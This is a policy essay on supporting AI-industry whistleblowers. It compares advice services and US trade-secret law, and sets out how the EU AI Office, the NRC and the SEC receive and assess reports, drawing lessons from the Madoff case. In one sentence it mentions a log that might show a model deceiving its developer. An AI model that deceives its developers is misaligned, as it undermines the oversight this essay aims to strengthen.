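The Charity Commission's *Financial history PROTECT (WHISTLEBLOWING ADVICE) LIMITED* gives the charity's 2024 income as £1.09 million and its spending as £1.04 million. That spending comes to about £310 per case, but the advice itself must cost less, since Protect also campaigns, does research and trains employers. AI cases would probably cost much more, because some would need several days of a specialist's time.

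Government contracts supplied about 12% of Protect's income in 2024 and donations about 3%. Protect calls its work for employers a key source of income. This work may well improve how employers treat whistleblowers, but it would create a conflict of interest if an AI company became a client and one of its engineers then called the advice line. An advice service for AI insiders that sells training to companies should at least publish its client list.

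One of Protect's cases on a technical subject shows the limits of a legal service. It advised Rowaa Ahmar, who worked in public affairs at the energy company Drax. According to Protect, she found evidence that Drax had misled the public, the government and the energy regulator about its use of biomass. Protect explained her rights and how to bring a claim, and she and Drax eventually settled. Ahmar already had her evidence, but an AI tester may call because she can't tell whether she has any. Health and social care provided 27% of Protect's cases in 2025 and education 13%, so an engineer in London could expect good advice on British law but would need to ask someone else about a model evaluation.

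The authority that receives reports knows its own remit best and could answer some questions about scope in a sentence. The EU AI Office tells whistleblowers whether their report falls within its remit, but only after they submit it. But if someone called for advice before reporting, an official who heard about a dangerous model might feel obliged to act, even if the caller only wanted an opinion.

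Independent advice matters less if the danger is obvious. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity with statutory powers to protect children at risk, runs a whistleblowing advice line. Professionals can call it if, for example, their organisation has no clear safeguarding procedures (NSPCC, *Whistleblowing Commissioned Helpline Report*, 2025). A teacher who fears that a child is being abused probably wants the listener to be able to act, but an AI employee who is unsure whether a test result means anything may not.

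A regulator can also pay or appoint someone else to give the advice. Protect (2025) runs a dedicated line for charity workers on behalf of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. This seems the best model for an AI authority to copy. The authority could explain its remit to the advisers, and callers would still speak to an organisation that does not investigate. The service would also need access to technical specialists, whom Third Opinion was set up to find.

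### How Third Opinion works

Third Opinion is open to people who work on frontier AI, and also to lawyers and journalists who need a specialist's view. The concern must relate to the public interest and must not be public yet. It can be as small as a company failing to follow up the findings of its red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The process has six steps:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify them or their employer.
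2. They submit it through an anonymous form on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and receive a code for logging back in. AIWI stores no contact details and so cannot notify them of a reply.
3. AIWI arranges an anonymous call to improve the question. The insider keeps the camera off, gives no name and says only what type of organisation they work for.
4. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The insider can suggest people, and AIWI recruits others for the particular question. Experts see the question only after they accept confidentiality terms.
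5. AIWI passes on the answers and any follow-up questions. This can take several weeks.
6. The insider stops there or asks for an introduction to a support organisation whose lawyers can receive confidential information. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates the process with an imaginary employee called Tom, whose company does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After the call, the question becomes which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should or should not, and what leading labs have done publicly. Three researchers answer the question, two suggested by Tom and one AIWI knew. Tom then applies their criteria to his own company and persuades his team to change its policy.

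The improved question gives Tom something he can compare with the facts, whereas "should my lab publish?" invites a general opinion. AIWI recommends this approach for other subjects too. An insider can ask which signs would justify immediate escalation, what standard practice is, or how worrying some behaviour would be in a given context.

Choosing experts jointly helps because an insider often knows who the best specialists are but is afraid to write to them. It does not fully ensure independence, because AIWI excludes experts with a meaningful connection to the insider's organisation but knows only what type of organisation it is. An expert who consults for the insider's employer could therefore be chosen. The insider may recognise the conflict if they learn the expert's name, but AIWI shares it only if the expert agrees. The insider can also refuse to let an unnamed expert see the question.

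Several weeks may be too long to wait if the company plans to release a model within days, although AIWI offers to try to speed things up. Users also have to protect themselves, and AIWI tells them to avoid work computers, connect from a public network they rarely use and disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own machine. These precautions are sensible, but they will put off some people who only want to ask a question.

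AIWI publishes no figures on how many people have used Third Opinion, how long they waited or what they did with the answers. Anonymity makes follow-up difficult, but AIWI could publish a yearly count of questions and the median waiting time without identifying anyone. Protect does ask its callers for feedback. In 2025, 89% of those who replied said they understood their rights and options better after the call, although Protect warns that few replied.

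For the final step, AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists support organisations. One of them, Psst, offers confidential consultations with lawyers admitted to practise in California, and can match people who have separately reported similar things. AIWI acknowledges that most such organisations have no AI expertise, so if the law permits, it introduces them to the experts who answered the original question. The specialist who explained in general terms when a developer should repeat an evaluation could then help the tester's lawyer understand the tester's actual records.

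### Why technical advice is legally harder to get

In the United States, the tester has clearer legal protection for showing a trade secret to her lawyer than for showing it to the biologist who could interpret it. The federal immunity for reporting a suspected violation covers confidential disclosures to an attorney or, "either directly or indirectly", to an official (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI). A person can also disclose a secret under seal in a legal complaint (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). The immunity does not mention independent technical experts, so the tester cannot count on it if she sends the evaluation records to a university researcher, even one who promises to keep them secret.

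Much of what she knows may not be a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues argue that a safety process may be a trade secret if it gives the company a competitive advantage, but that the result of the process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be. This argument is reasonable, but she should not rely on it without a lawyer's advice. The company could reply that the result shows competitors how capable its model is. Her contract may also forbid her to share confidential information, whether or not it is a trade secret.

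She can reduce the problem by telling her lawyer everything and letting the lawyer consult the expert. The trade-secret immunity protects her from liability for giving the secret to the lawyer, and attorney-client privilege normally prevents the company from forcing either of them to reveal what they discussed. US courts sometimes extend the privilege to an expert whose help the lawyer needs to give legal advice, but this does not settle whether the immunity covers the expert too. A careful lawyer would therefore pass on only what the expert needs and would get a confidentiality agreement first.

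A colleague who knows of a danger but not of any broken law cannot count on the immunity, even when he shows the records to a lawyer. He can still describe his situation to the lawyer in general terms and ask what he may safely disclose.

The immunity covers disclosures to government officials, so an authority's own specialists can look at the records directly, which gives their advice an advantage over an outside expert's. It is less clear that the immunity applies if the tester only asks the authority for an opinion, since she may not yet be reporting anything.

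Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. They would also protect people who help a whistleblower, for example by connecting them with legal or technical support. Two of the five authors work for Psst and one for AIWI, so they are partly asking Congress to protect their own work. Their proposal would make it safer to run an advisory service, but Congress would still need to say expressly that an insider may show a trade secret to an independent expert. A law that protects the person who introduces them does not necessarily allow the disclosure.

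### What an abstract question leaves out

An insider can avoid much of this legal risk by asking a question that doesn't reveal the secret. The tester would like to ask whether the score of version 1 still applies to version 2, and to attach the scores and a description of the new training. She could instead ask, "If a developer trains a model further on scientific problem-solving, when should it repeat a biological-weapons evaluation?" A specialist can give a useful answer, perhaps that the developer should repeat it whenever the model improves markedly on ordinary biology tests. If she asked only how often companies should repeat safety tests, the answer would be too general to help.

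Even the useful version of the tester's question leaves something out. Suppose the records show that the testers gave version 1 only one attempt at each task. A specialist who read the records might notice at once that the original result was too low. The tester doesn't think to mention the single attempt because she has always worked this way. An expert who sees only her question can correct her reasoning about the problem she has noticed, but can't point out one she has missed.

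She also has to finish the assessment herself. If the expert tells her that a marked improvement on biology tests should trigger a new evaluation, she must decide whether a rise from 61% to 68% counts as marked. She can ask the expert about the size of the improvement, but each detail she adds makes the company easier to recognise.

Removing the company's name may not be enough to hide the source. Few companies publish biological-weapons evaluations, and fewer release a new version three months later. AIWI advises insiders to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and to ask whether that person could tell where it came from. The tester should leave out the three-month gap, which the expert does not need to know.

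An abstract question works best when the expert can compare the situation with public practice. In AIWI's example, a company ties a non-disparagement agreement to an employee's equity, and a lawyer can say what is normal without knowing who the employer is. An abstract question works poorly for a log that may show a model deceiving its developer, since a specialist would need to read what the model wrote. An insider with that kind of evidence may do better to skip the abstract question and start with a lawyer.

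### A public body that decides on reasonable cause

An official opinion could give an insider more certainty than a private expert can. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a public office that would receive and investigate reports from across the AI industry. They suggest it could include an advice body to help people through the process and determine whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. They give the example of an employee who has to judge whether an unreleased system is potentially high-risk.

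Beri and Baker's evidence supports the general need for help better than it supports this particular body. They randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and in at least 40% the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Beri and Baker also had the impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to decide well, and they cite a study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. But at least 90% of the people in their sample knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing, so the sample provides little evidence about people who are unsure whether they have seen wrongdoing. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, it also contains only successful and well-known cases, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent for lack of advice.

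They do not say what legal effect the body's decision would have. One danger is that the body becomes a gatekeeper. Suppose it tells the tester that she has no reasonable cause, because another team might have evaluated version 2. She may give up, although an investigator could have settled this by asking the company for the test date. It would be worse if she reported anyway and the staff who sort incoming reports treated the body's decision as a reason to ignore her report.

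The legislature could avoid this by giving legal effect only to a favourable decision. If the body found reasonable cause and the employee had described the facts honestly, the employer could not later dispute that her belief was reasonable. The staff who receive reports would not see a refusal. Companies might object that nobody had heard their side, but the decision would cover only what the employee could reasonably believe from the information she had, and the company could still defend itself against the report.

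Advice may also be less independent if it comes from the office that investigates reports. An office that receives too many weak reports has a reason to discourage them, and one that needs a big success has a reason to encourage a risky report. Its advisers may also be reluctant to tell someone that another regulator, or the company's own board, would be a better recipient. The Dutch House shows that one organisation can both advise and investigate, but its figures don't measure how many people stayed away because it does both. A separate organisation, funded by the office on the model suggested by the Charity Commission's line, would be safer. It should pass nothing to investigators without the person's consent.

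The body's records could also be used against the person it advised. In a later dispute, the company could ask a court for everything the tester told the body, including her doubts. Public records laws might also apply. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, but a question an employee asks before deciding whether to report may not count as a report. Third Opinion limits this risk by collecting little information and deleting it, but AIWI's *Contact Hub* still warns that its conversations about finding a support organisation are not legally privileged and could be disclosed in legal proceedings.

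A public body may not be free to delete its files so quickly, and deletion could also hurt the employee, who might need the advice later to show that her belief was reasonable. A lawyer's file avoids part of this problem because the client can usually choose whether to reveal it, although revealing one favourable opinion may oblige her to reveal related ones. If legislators create an advice body, they should state in the law who can obtain its files and whether an employee is protected from retaliation once she asks it a question.

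## Receiving a report and deciding what to do with it

Suppose the tester has taken advice and sends her concern about version 2 to the EU AI Office. Her report is unsigned and consists of a few paragraphs and two attached test records. The Office has to work out whether it is responsible for the matter, how quickly it must act and who can judge the technical claim.

An authority can divide this work into eight steps:

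1. Acknowledge the report.
2. Secure the whistleblower's identity.
3. Check whether the authority is competent to handle the subject.
4. Judge how urgent the report is.
5. Ask the whistleblower follow-up questions.
6. Route the report to someone who can make a technical assessment.
7. Refer the matter elsewhere, investigate it or close it.
8. Tell the whistleblower what happened.

Some of these steps overlap. In particular, somebody should check whether the report describes an emergency on the day it arrives, even if the authority has not yet confirmed that it is competent to handle the report.

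### Deadlines at the AI Office and the nuclear regulator

Eucrim reports the AI Office's deadlines, and most of what is public about the office's staffing comes from AIWI. The European Commission's main page about the tool gives neither deadlines nor a staff number. AIWI gives the deadline for confirming receipt as seven days, while eucrim gives it as seven working days, which is at least nine calendar days. AIWI, which had advised on the channel's policies, based its account on what the Commission published on launch day and says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

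According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports. AIWI lists this as a confidentiality measure, and it limits how many people see a report in its original form. But AIWI doesn't give the staff members' qualifications, so it is unclear whether any of them could interpret a model evaluation or whether they would have to pass every technical report to a colleague.

An older comparison is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which receives safety reports from workers at nuclear plants and from anyone else. It calls these reports allegations, and its *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out how staff must handle them. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a public guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the target for resolving them.

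| Step | AI Office | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 7 working days | Normally 30 calendar days |
| Decide on competence | 14 working days | No separate deadline |
| Decide how to assess the report | No published deadline | Normally 30 calendar days, sooner if urgent |
| Report back | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | Aim to resolve in 180 days, with an update if it takes longer |

The AI Office replies sooner, but the NRC has a deadline for the most important step in a technical case, deciding who will examine the concern and how. A board that includes someone from the responsible technical office normally makes that decision within about a month. The AI Office could confirm on time that it has received the report and has authority to handle it, and still not have a specialist read the tester's records for two months.

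### Acknowledging the report and protecting the source

The NRC restates the person's concerns in its acknowledgement letter. This practice is worth copying for AI reports, because an official can easily change the meaning of a technical claim while summarising it. The tester wrote that she found no biological-weapons evaluation of version 2. If the acknowledgement says she reported that version 2 is dangerous, she can correct it before anyone spends a month investigating a claim she didn't make.

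Sometimes an authority should not acknowledge a report. OSIG, Luxembourg's office for whistleblower reports, doesn't send an acknowledgement if the whistleblower refuses one or if sending it is likely to reveal who they are. For example, an email from a regulator could expose a whistleblower if it arrived on a work phone. The AI Office avoids this problem with a secure inbox in its reporting tool, where whistleblowers can read replies and answer questions without giving a name.

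The NRC has a cruder method for following up with anonymous telephone callers. If the caller's number appears on the display, staff record it, tell the caller they have it and ask whether they may call back in the rare case that they need to. Calling back may save an investigation that depends on one more detail, but a frightened caller could reasonably hang up. An anonymous inbox is better for both sides, provided that the whistleblower logs in to check it.

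AIWI reports that the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties, and that the Office has voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that the Whistleblower Directive sets for national authorities. The Directive allows disclosure without consent when the law requires it for an investigation or court proceedings, so the Office might still reveal the tester's identity in those cases.

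The NRC also tells people at the start that it may have to reveal their names because of an urgent safety problem, a court order, a freedom of information request or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing. Otherwise it neither confirms nor denies to the company that a particular person made a report. Staff file each case under a number and, where practical, remove identifying details before they pass documents to the people who will examine them. Inspectors can raise the underlying problem at a plant without saying it came from an allegation, and need a senior official's approval to tell the company that it did.

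The report's details could still identify the tester, so the intake staff could write a short technical summary for the specialists that leaves out the date she looked and the folder she looked in. The staff should keep the original report, since a specialist may later need its exact wording.

The NRC does not accept information off the record, and its staff tell callers that the agency will treat everything they say as official. This is fairer than letting callers believe the conversation is private.

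### Checking competence

The AI Office has three reporting channels, and someone in a hurry could choose the wrong one. Former employees, shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory body can use the anonymous whistleblower tool, according to the Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Anyone can use the complaint tool, but they must give a name and contact details, and it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can report infringements of those articles through the third channel, also under its own name (the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*).

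The tester's concern is about Article 55, so only the whistleblower tool suits her. If she used the complaint tool by mistake, she would give her name and then learn that the tool excludes her subject. With her agreement, staff should move the report to the right channel instead of telling her to start again.

Which authority should handle a report can also depend on how the company built its product. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that the AI Office mainly supervises AI systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A report about a medical chatbot might therefore belong to the AI Office if the developer trained the model itself, but to a national authority if it licensed the model from another firm. The employee may know which is true even if the official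 has only the product's name.

The Office should not close a report merely because it identifies no infringement. The Commission also invites information about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, and AIWI expects the Office to assess concerns and give feedback even when they turn out not to involve a violation. The NRC similarly has no threshold for accepting a concern that fits its broad definition of an allegation, which includes any claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities it regulates. A coordinator acting alone can refer a case elsewhere only if it is clearly outside the agency's remit, and doubtful cases go to the board.

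OSIG does this sorting for other authorities. It helps identify the body that will investigate a report, but does not investigate reports itself. A country that divides responsibility for AI among many regulators could use such an office, but the office's staff would need enough technical knowledge to tell which regulator a report concerned.

Retaliation complaints can be another source of safety reports. In the United States, a nuclear worker who claims retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor. When the department tells the NRC about a complaint from someone who hasn't reported to the NRC, the NRC obtains a copy and puts the safety concern through its own process. California could do something similar with AI cases. If the tester lost her job and complained only to the Labor Commissioner, that office could ask whether she wanted the Attorney General to see her concern about version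 2.

### Judging urgency

A company could release a model in fourteen working days (nearly three weeks), so an authority needs a much faster check for emergencies. At the NRC, the employee who receives an allegation, their supervisor and an allegation coordinator first assess whether it may involve an "overriding safety issue". If so, they brief management at once and can act before the board meets. In ordinary cases, the employee has five calendar days to send the coordinator a written account.

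For an AI report, the official could start with four questions:

- Has the company already released the model, or has it set a date?
- Is there any sign that someone is using the dangerous capability?
- Can the company still undo the harm? It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.
- Might the company soon delete the evidence, for example under a routine rule for old logs?

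The tester's case is moderately urgent by these measures. The company has released version 2, so any danger already exists, but nobody has reported misuse and the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If she wrote instead that the company would release version 3 for download on Friday, also without a test, a specialist should read her report the same day.

An official without technical training can ask all four questions but may misjudge the answers. For example, "the refusal rate fell to 3% after fine-tuning" could describe a harmless change to a research model or the loss of most safeguards on a public one. Intake staff therefore need a specialist they can reach within hours, including at weekends if the authority wants to be able to stop a release.

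Urgency also affects how much the authority can protect the source. In an emergency, the NRC normally phones the company immediately and confirms in writing, because the company can fix the problem fastest. It does this even if it could reveal who reported the problem. If the source has a formal confidentiality agreement, staff normally give them a chance to object first, but can still proceed. An AI authority should decide in advance which dangers would justify risking a source's exposure and list them on its reporting page.

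### Asking follow-up questions

Whistleblowers rarely know what information an investigator needs. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received an anonymous claim that workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to raise concerns. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, the claim was not specific enough to evaluate. A few more facts, such as the department and roughly when the problem began, might have been enough.

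The tester's report is more specific, but a specialist would still want to know:

- the exact identifiers of both versions
- which test systems she searched and which she could not open
- what the company changed in the further training
- whether a colleague told her that a test existed or was unnecessary
- whether the published report contains a version number anywhere.

The second question could change the case, because another team may keep its evaluations in its own system. A generalist might not think to ask it, so a specialist should help write the questions. The important questions should go out together, since an anonymous whistleblower may log in only once a fortnight.

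Staff should ask the whistleblower what she already knows and avoid sending her back to look for more. A new search of the test records could show up in the access logs, and copying extra files could weaken her legal position. The authority can ask the company for those records directly.

A good source can save investigators a lot of work. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions among many entities, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas and more precise requests. In an AI case, a whistleblower might similarly give investigators the internal name of an evaluation. Without that name, the company could answer a request truthfully and still leave out the relevant file.

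The NRC's technical staff sometimes interview the person who raised a concern. If someone asks for an interview to explain a concern more clearly, staff must make every effort to arrange it, and the agency can pay for travel. An anonymous text conversation is safer for the tester, but a specialist may learn more from talking to her for ten minutes than from several rounds of written questions.

### How the NRC arranges a technical assessment

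After the coordinator registers an allegation, staff in the responsible office clarify the concerns and propose how to evaluate them. They take the proposal to an Allegation Review Board, which has at least three members: a senior manager as chair, the coordinator, and another responsible person from the office that will handle the case. A lawyer and an investigator should also attend if the allegation involves deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation.

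An allegation often contains several concerns, so the board considers the safety significance of each one separately. It then assigns the work and estimates when staff will finish. Staff may carry out an inspection, review documents, ask the company for information or request help from technical specialists at headquarters. The coordinator records the board's reasons. If important new facts appear, the board meets again. It should also review most cases still open after six months, and about every four months after that.

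Under this arrangement, the specialists make the technical assessment and the chair decides how much effort the agency will put in. A small AI authority might be tempted to give both decisions to one official. The written reasons would also help if a report that the board had given a low priority later proved correct.

For the tester's report, a board might include a manager, the case officer, a lawyer and someone who evaluates models. It could assign the evaluator to compare the two versions and bring in a biologist only if version 2 was much better at biology. This would save the biologist's time, though the evaluator might overlook a small improvement that mattered in a laboratory. In a case about weapons, a short early conversation seems worth the biologist's time.

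### Asking the company or investigating directly

A regulator can often answer a technical question fastest by asking the company. The NRC tells staff to do this "whenever possible and appropriate", since the company has the equipment, the records and the people. Except in emergencies, staff should generally not ask the company if the request would expose the source or damage an investigation, or if the allegation concerns the senior managers who would receive the request.

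The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this practice in a letter to the NRC. It argued that a company has an inherent conflict of interest when it investigates its own management, and that the whistleblower probably had a good reason for going to the regulator instead. It also pointed out that the NRC, unlike the company, can issue subpoenas and question people under oath.

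The NRC's rules address part of the objection. In its request, the agency sets out how independent and qualified the company's reviewers should be, and the company must describe how it met those expectations. If the company interviewed people or checked a sample of equipment, the NRC expects it to justify the number of interviews, the questions and the size of the sample. These conditions make a careless answer easier to spot, but the NRC can't use them to find a document that the company leaves out.

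An AI authority could ask the company for facts that it can check against other records and leave the judgement to its own specialists. For example, it could ask for the date, model version and settings of every biological evaluation since version 1. It should not ask the company whether the old result "remains valid", because that is the point in dispute. Asking for all dangerous-capability evaluations from the last three releases would also reveal less about the whistleblower's report than asking about one missing test.

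Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents from a provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. An evaluation would show how much help version 2 gives, but not what the company knew when it published its report. Because an evaluation takes much more work than a document request, the Office would probably ask for the records first, unless the danger was urgent or the company's answer did not fit the tester's evidence.

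If a report belongs with another authority, the one that received it has to choose between protecting the source and passing on the warning. For ordinary complaints, the AI Office refers a case to a national authority only with the person's prior consent. The NRC passes some concerns to state regulators even if the person refuses to be named, but leaves out their identity. In a small AI team, the details of a report could identify someone even without a name, so requiring consent is the better rule for most cases. An authority may still need an exception for a serious danger that only another body can stop.

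### Giving feedback

Feedback also lets the whistleblower catch mistakes. The NRC encourages people to stay in contact so that they can comment on its conclusions. Suppose the AI Office tells the tester that the company has produced an evaluation of version 2 and that the Office plans to close the case. She may be able to point out that the evaluation is dated two weeks after her report, or that the company ran it with safeguards on but tested version 1 without them.

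Feedback is useful only if it describes what the authority checked. If the Office says only that it has "taken appropriate action", the whistleblower has nothing to correct. The Office may have to withhold company secrets or details of an investigation. When people report security concerns to the NRC, it warns them from the start that it may tell them little. But the Office should usually be able to say which question the specialists examined and whether they consider it settled.

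The authority should also give reasons when it rejects a report early. If the AI Office tells the tester on the fourteenth working day that it is rejecting her report because her concern is about document formatting, she can reply immediately that it is about an untested model.

### How many reports to expect

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, each usually containing one to three concerns. The yearly total ranged from about 170 to 270 between 2020 and 2024. Over those five years, the NRC substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about users of nuclear materials. Unsubstantiated concerns may still have been reasonable, and some lacked the detail that staff needed.

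Most of these reports do not require difficult engineering. Retaliation was the largest single category in 2024, although deliberate wrongdoing was larger when the NRC counted falsified records and counterfeit parts as part of it. The third largest was a "chilling effect", in which workers feel discouraged from raising concerns. Engineering, electrical and instrumentation problems were among the many smaller categories that together made up about a fifth of reactor concerns. An AI authority could see a similar pattern, with many reports about ignored warnings or altered documents and fewer about how a model behaves. It would still need specialists to assess the reports about model behavior and to notice when a complaint about a manager also contains a technical warning.

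Reports can arrive in bursts. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 4 allegations from outside sources about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. The NRC sent a specialist in safety culture, whose team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers. Inspectors who had spoken to 12 people from other departments in the same year had found no fear of raising concerns, so the agency would have missed the problem if it had relied on those interviews alone. An AI authority should likewise consider all the reports about a company together, since five weak reports about the same evaluation team may deserve more attention than any one of them alone.

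The NRC's annual report does not give the time staff took to close allegations, but the agency's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* gives a partial view. About 80 allegations concerning operating reactors were still open at the end of June 2026. At least two of those about the Clinton plant in Illinois were received in 2024 or earlier, so they had been open for at least 18 months, compared with the goal of 180 days. Some delays are understandable, because an investigation into retaliation alone can take a year. But if an AI company releases a new model every few months, an answer that takes 18 months would mostly concern a product the company no longer sells.

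The SEC received 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Whistleblower 2024 Report Details Continued Success of Program* (2024), and the SEC reports about 27,000 for fiscal 2025. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* puts the number from everyone else at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. The equivalent figure for 2025 is about 15,000, so tips from everyone else grew by roughly a third in a year, while the total grew by 8%.

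The number of these tips per staff member is uncertain because the SEC's latest report gives no headcount for its whistleblower office. The office's staff is sometimes put at 30 to 50, but that estimate is unconfirmed. The SEC also does not say who screens the tips, so the office's staff may not read them all. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the enforcement staff as lean and expects the agency to handle more work with fewer resources. The firm has an interest in presenting whistleblowers as indispensable, but the number of tips supports its point about the workload.

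The SEC's experience shows why an AI authority needs software that groups repeated reports, so that one persistent sender doesn't bury the rest. Staff should still read enough of that sender's reports to notice a true one. The authority should also not sort reports by the label the sender picks. Whistleblowers choose the categories for their tips to the SEC, and they labelled about 11% of the 2025 tips, or some 3,000, as corporate disclosures and financials. A report that an AI company had misled its shareholders about a dangerous model would probably get the same label as thousands of reports about accounting.

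### An invented example with 300 reports

Expertise at the first reading could affect the rest of the process, as an example with invented numbers shows. An authority receives 300 reports, close to the NRC's yearly volume, and 20 of them are serious. It can have either generalists or specialists read the reports and decide which ones get a full technical assessment.

| | Generalists | Specialists |
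|---|---|---|
| Serious reports passed on | 12 | 18 |
| Other reports passed on | 84 | 42 |
| Total files to assess | 96 | 60 |
| Serious reports missed | 8 | 2 |

The specialists miss a quarter as many serious reports as the generalists and send on 36 fewer files. The gap widens if assessors are scarce. If assessors have time for only 60 files and take them in random order, they will reach about 7 or 8 of the 12 serious cases the generalists sent on, but all 18 of those from the specialists.

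These results depend on two assumptions. The generalists recognise 60% of serious reports and the specialists 90%, which determines how many cases each group misses. The generalists also pass on 30% of the other 280 reports and the specialists 15%, which mostly determines how many files each group sends on. If the specialists recognised only 60% of serious reports, they would miss 8 as well, but would still send on only 54 files. If they recognised 90% but passed on 30% of the other reports, they would miss 2 and send on 102 files, more than the generalists.

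If only 5 of the 300 reports were serious, the generalists would miss 2 on average and the specialists usually one or none. The number of files would hardly change, at about 92 for the generalists and 49 for the specialists. An authority that expects few serious reports would therefore gain from specialists mainly by saving assessors' time, unless a single missed report could lead to a catastrophe, which is a reasonable fear in this field.

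The generalists could miss fewer serious reports by passing on everything they did not understand. They might then catch 18 of the 20 but also send on 170 others, for a total of 188 files. This rule is sensible for an authority that has plenty of assessors and no specialist at intake. With few assessors, it only moves the backlog from intake to assessment.

The actual difference between the groups could be smaller than in the example. A generalist can recognise a forged date or a missing test as well as a specialist, and a good reporting form would have fields for the model version and test conditions. But a specialist who spent years at an AI company may think reusing an old evaluation is normal, and so set the tester's report aside. In the example, every missed report is also lost, but a whistleblower who receives a prompt and specific rejection can sometimes correct the mistake.

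The authority can divide the reading between generalists and specialists. If 150 of the 300 reports are advertisements, duplicates or complaints about a subscription fee that the specialists would reject anyway, generalists could remove them first. The specialists would then read half as many reports and reach the same result. The generalists would need a strict rule that lets them reject a report because it has nothing to do with AI safety, but not because its technical claim seems unlikely.

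## Hiring technical staff

In 2000, 2001 and 2005, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned the SEC that Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York investment manager, was a fraud. His technical report was accurate, but the agency failed to act on it. In December 2008 Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with money from new ones. Unlike an AI insider, Markopolos did not work for the firm he reported, but the SEC's staff had much the same task as a regulator assessing an insider's report, since they had to decide whether a specialist's argument was right.

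### What Markopolos sent and who assessed it

The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated the failure and published a report of more than 450 pages in August 2009. Kotz (2009) summarised it for a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. In the 2005 version of his complaint, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", Markopolos listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He argued, among other things, that Madoff's returns were impossibly consistent and that Madoff could not have traded as many options as he claimed.

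An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. In internal emails that the SEC found in 2004, employees of another investment firm argued that Madoff could not be trading options on an exchange, because too few contracts changed hands there, or privately, because nobody would have taken the other side of such large deals. As a hypothetical example, a manager who reports buying 100,000 contracts on a day when the whole exchange traded 40,000 must explain where the rest came from. The arithmetic is easy, but a reader has to know how options trade to see that the question is decisive.

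Markopolos sent his complaints to the SEC's Boston office. In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an email he later forwarded to the Inspector General, Markopolos (2009) wrote that Boston passed the complaint to New York each time. Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief there, investigated it. After talking to her, he doubted that she had the "derivatives or mathematical background to understand the violations".

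That was one frustrated man's opinion, but the official finding is similar. According to Kotz, the enforcement staff were relatively inexperienced, did not see the significance of the analysis and expressed disbelief almost immediately. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* adds that some of the staff were junior and did not understand options. They also turned down Markopolos's offers of further evidence.

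The staff spent most of the investigation on two other questions, both familiar to securities lawyers: whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and whether the hedge funds that used him had told their own investors enough. Officials at an AI authority could also turn to familiar questions. If nobody there can judge whether version 2 of the model in the invented case is more dangerous than version 1, they may instead check whether the company published its report on time.

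*Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, points out that Madoff had deceived experienced market professionals for many years, as well as several earlier SEC teams. This is a fair argument against blaming one official, but a weaker argument that nobody could have known, because Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Those firms had no power to demand Madoff's records, but they had people who understood his claims.

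### Failures that had other causes

The SEC could have exposed Madoff without understanding options very well. Consultants who worked for Kotz considered verifying the trades with an independent third party the most critical step in such a case, and the SEC never completed it. The New York enforcement staff did ask a body that oversaw securities dealers whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. It replied that he held none, and the staff took the matter no further. They also drafted a letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe but decided not to send it.

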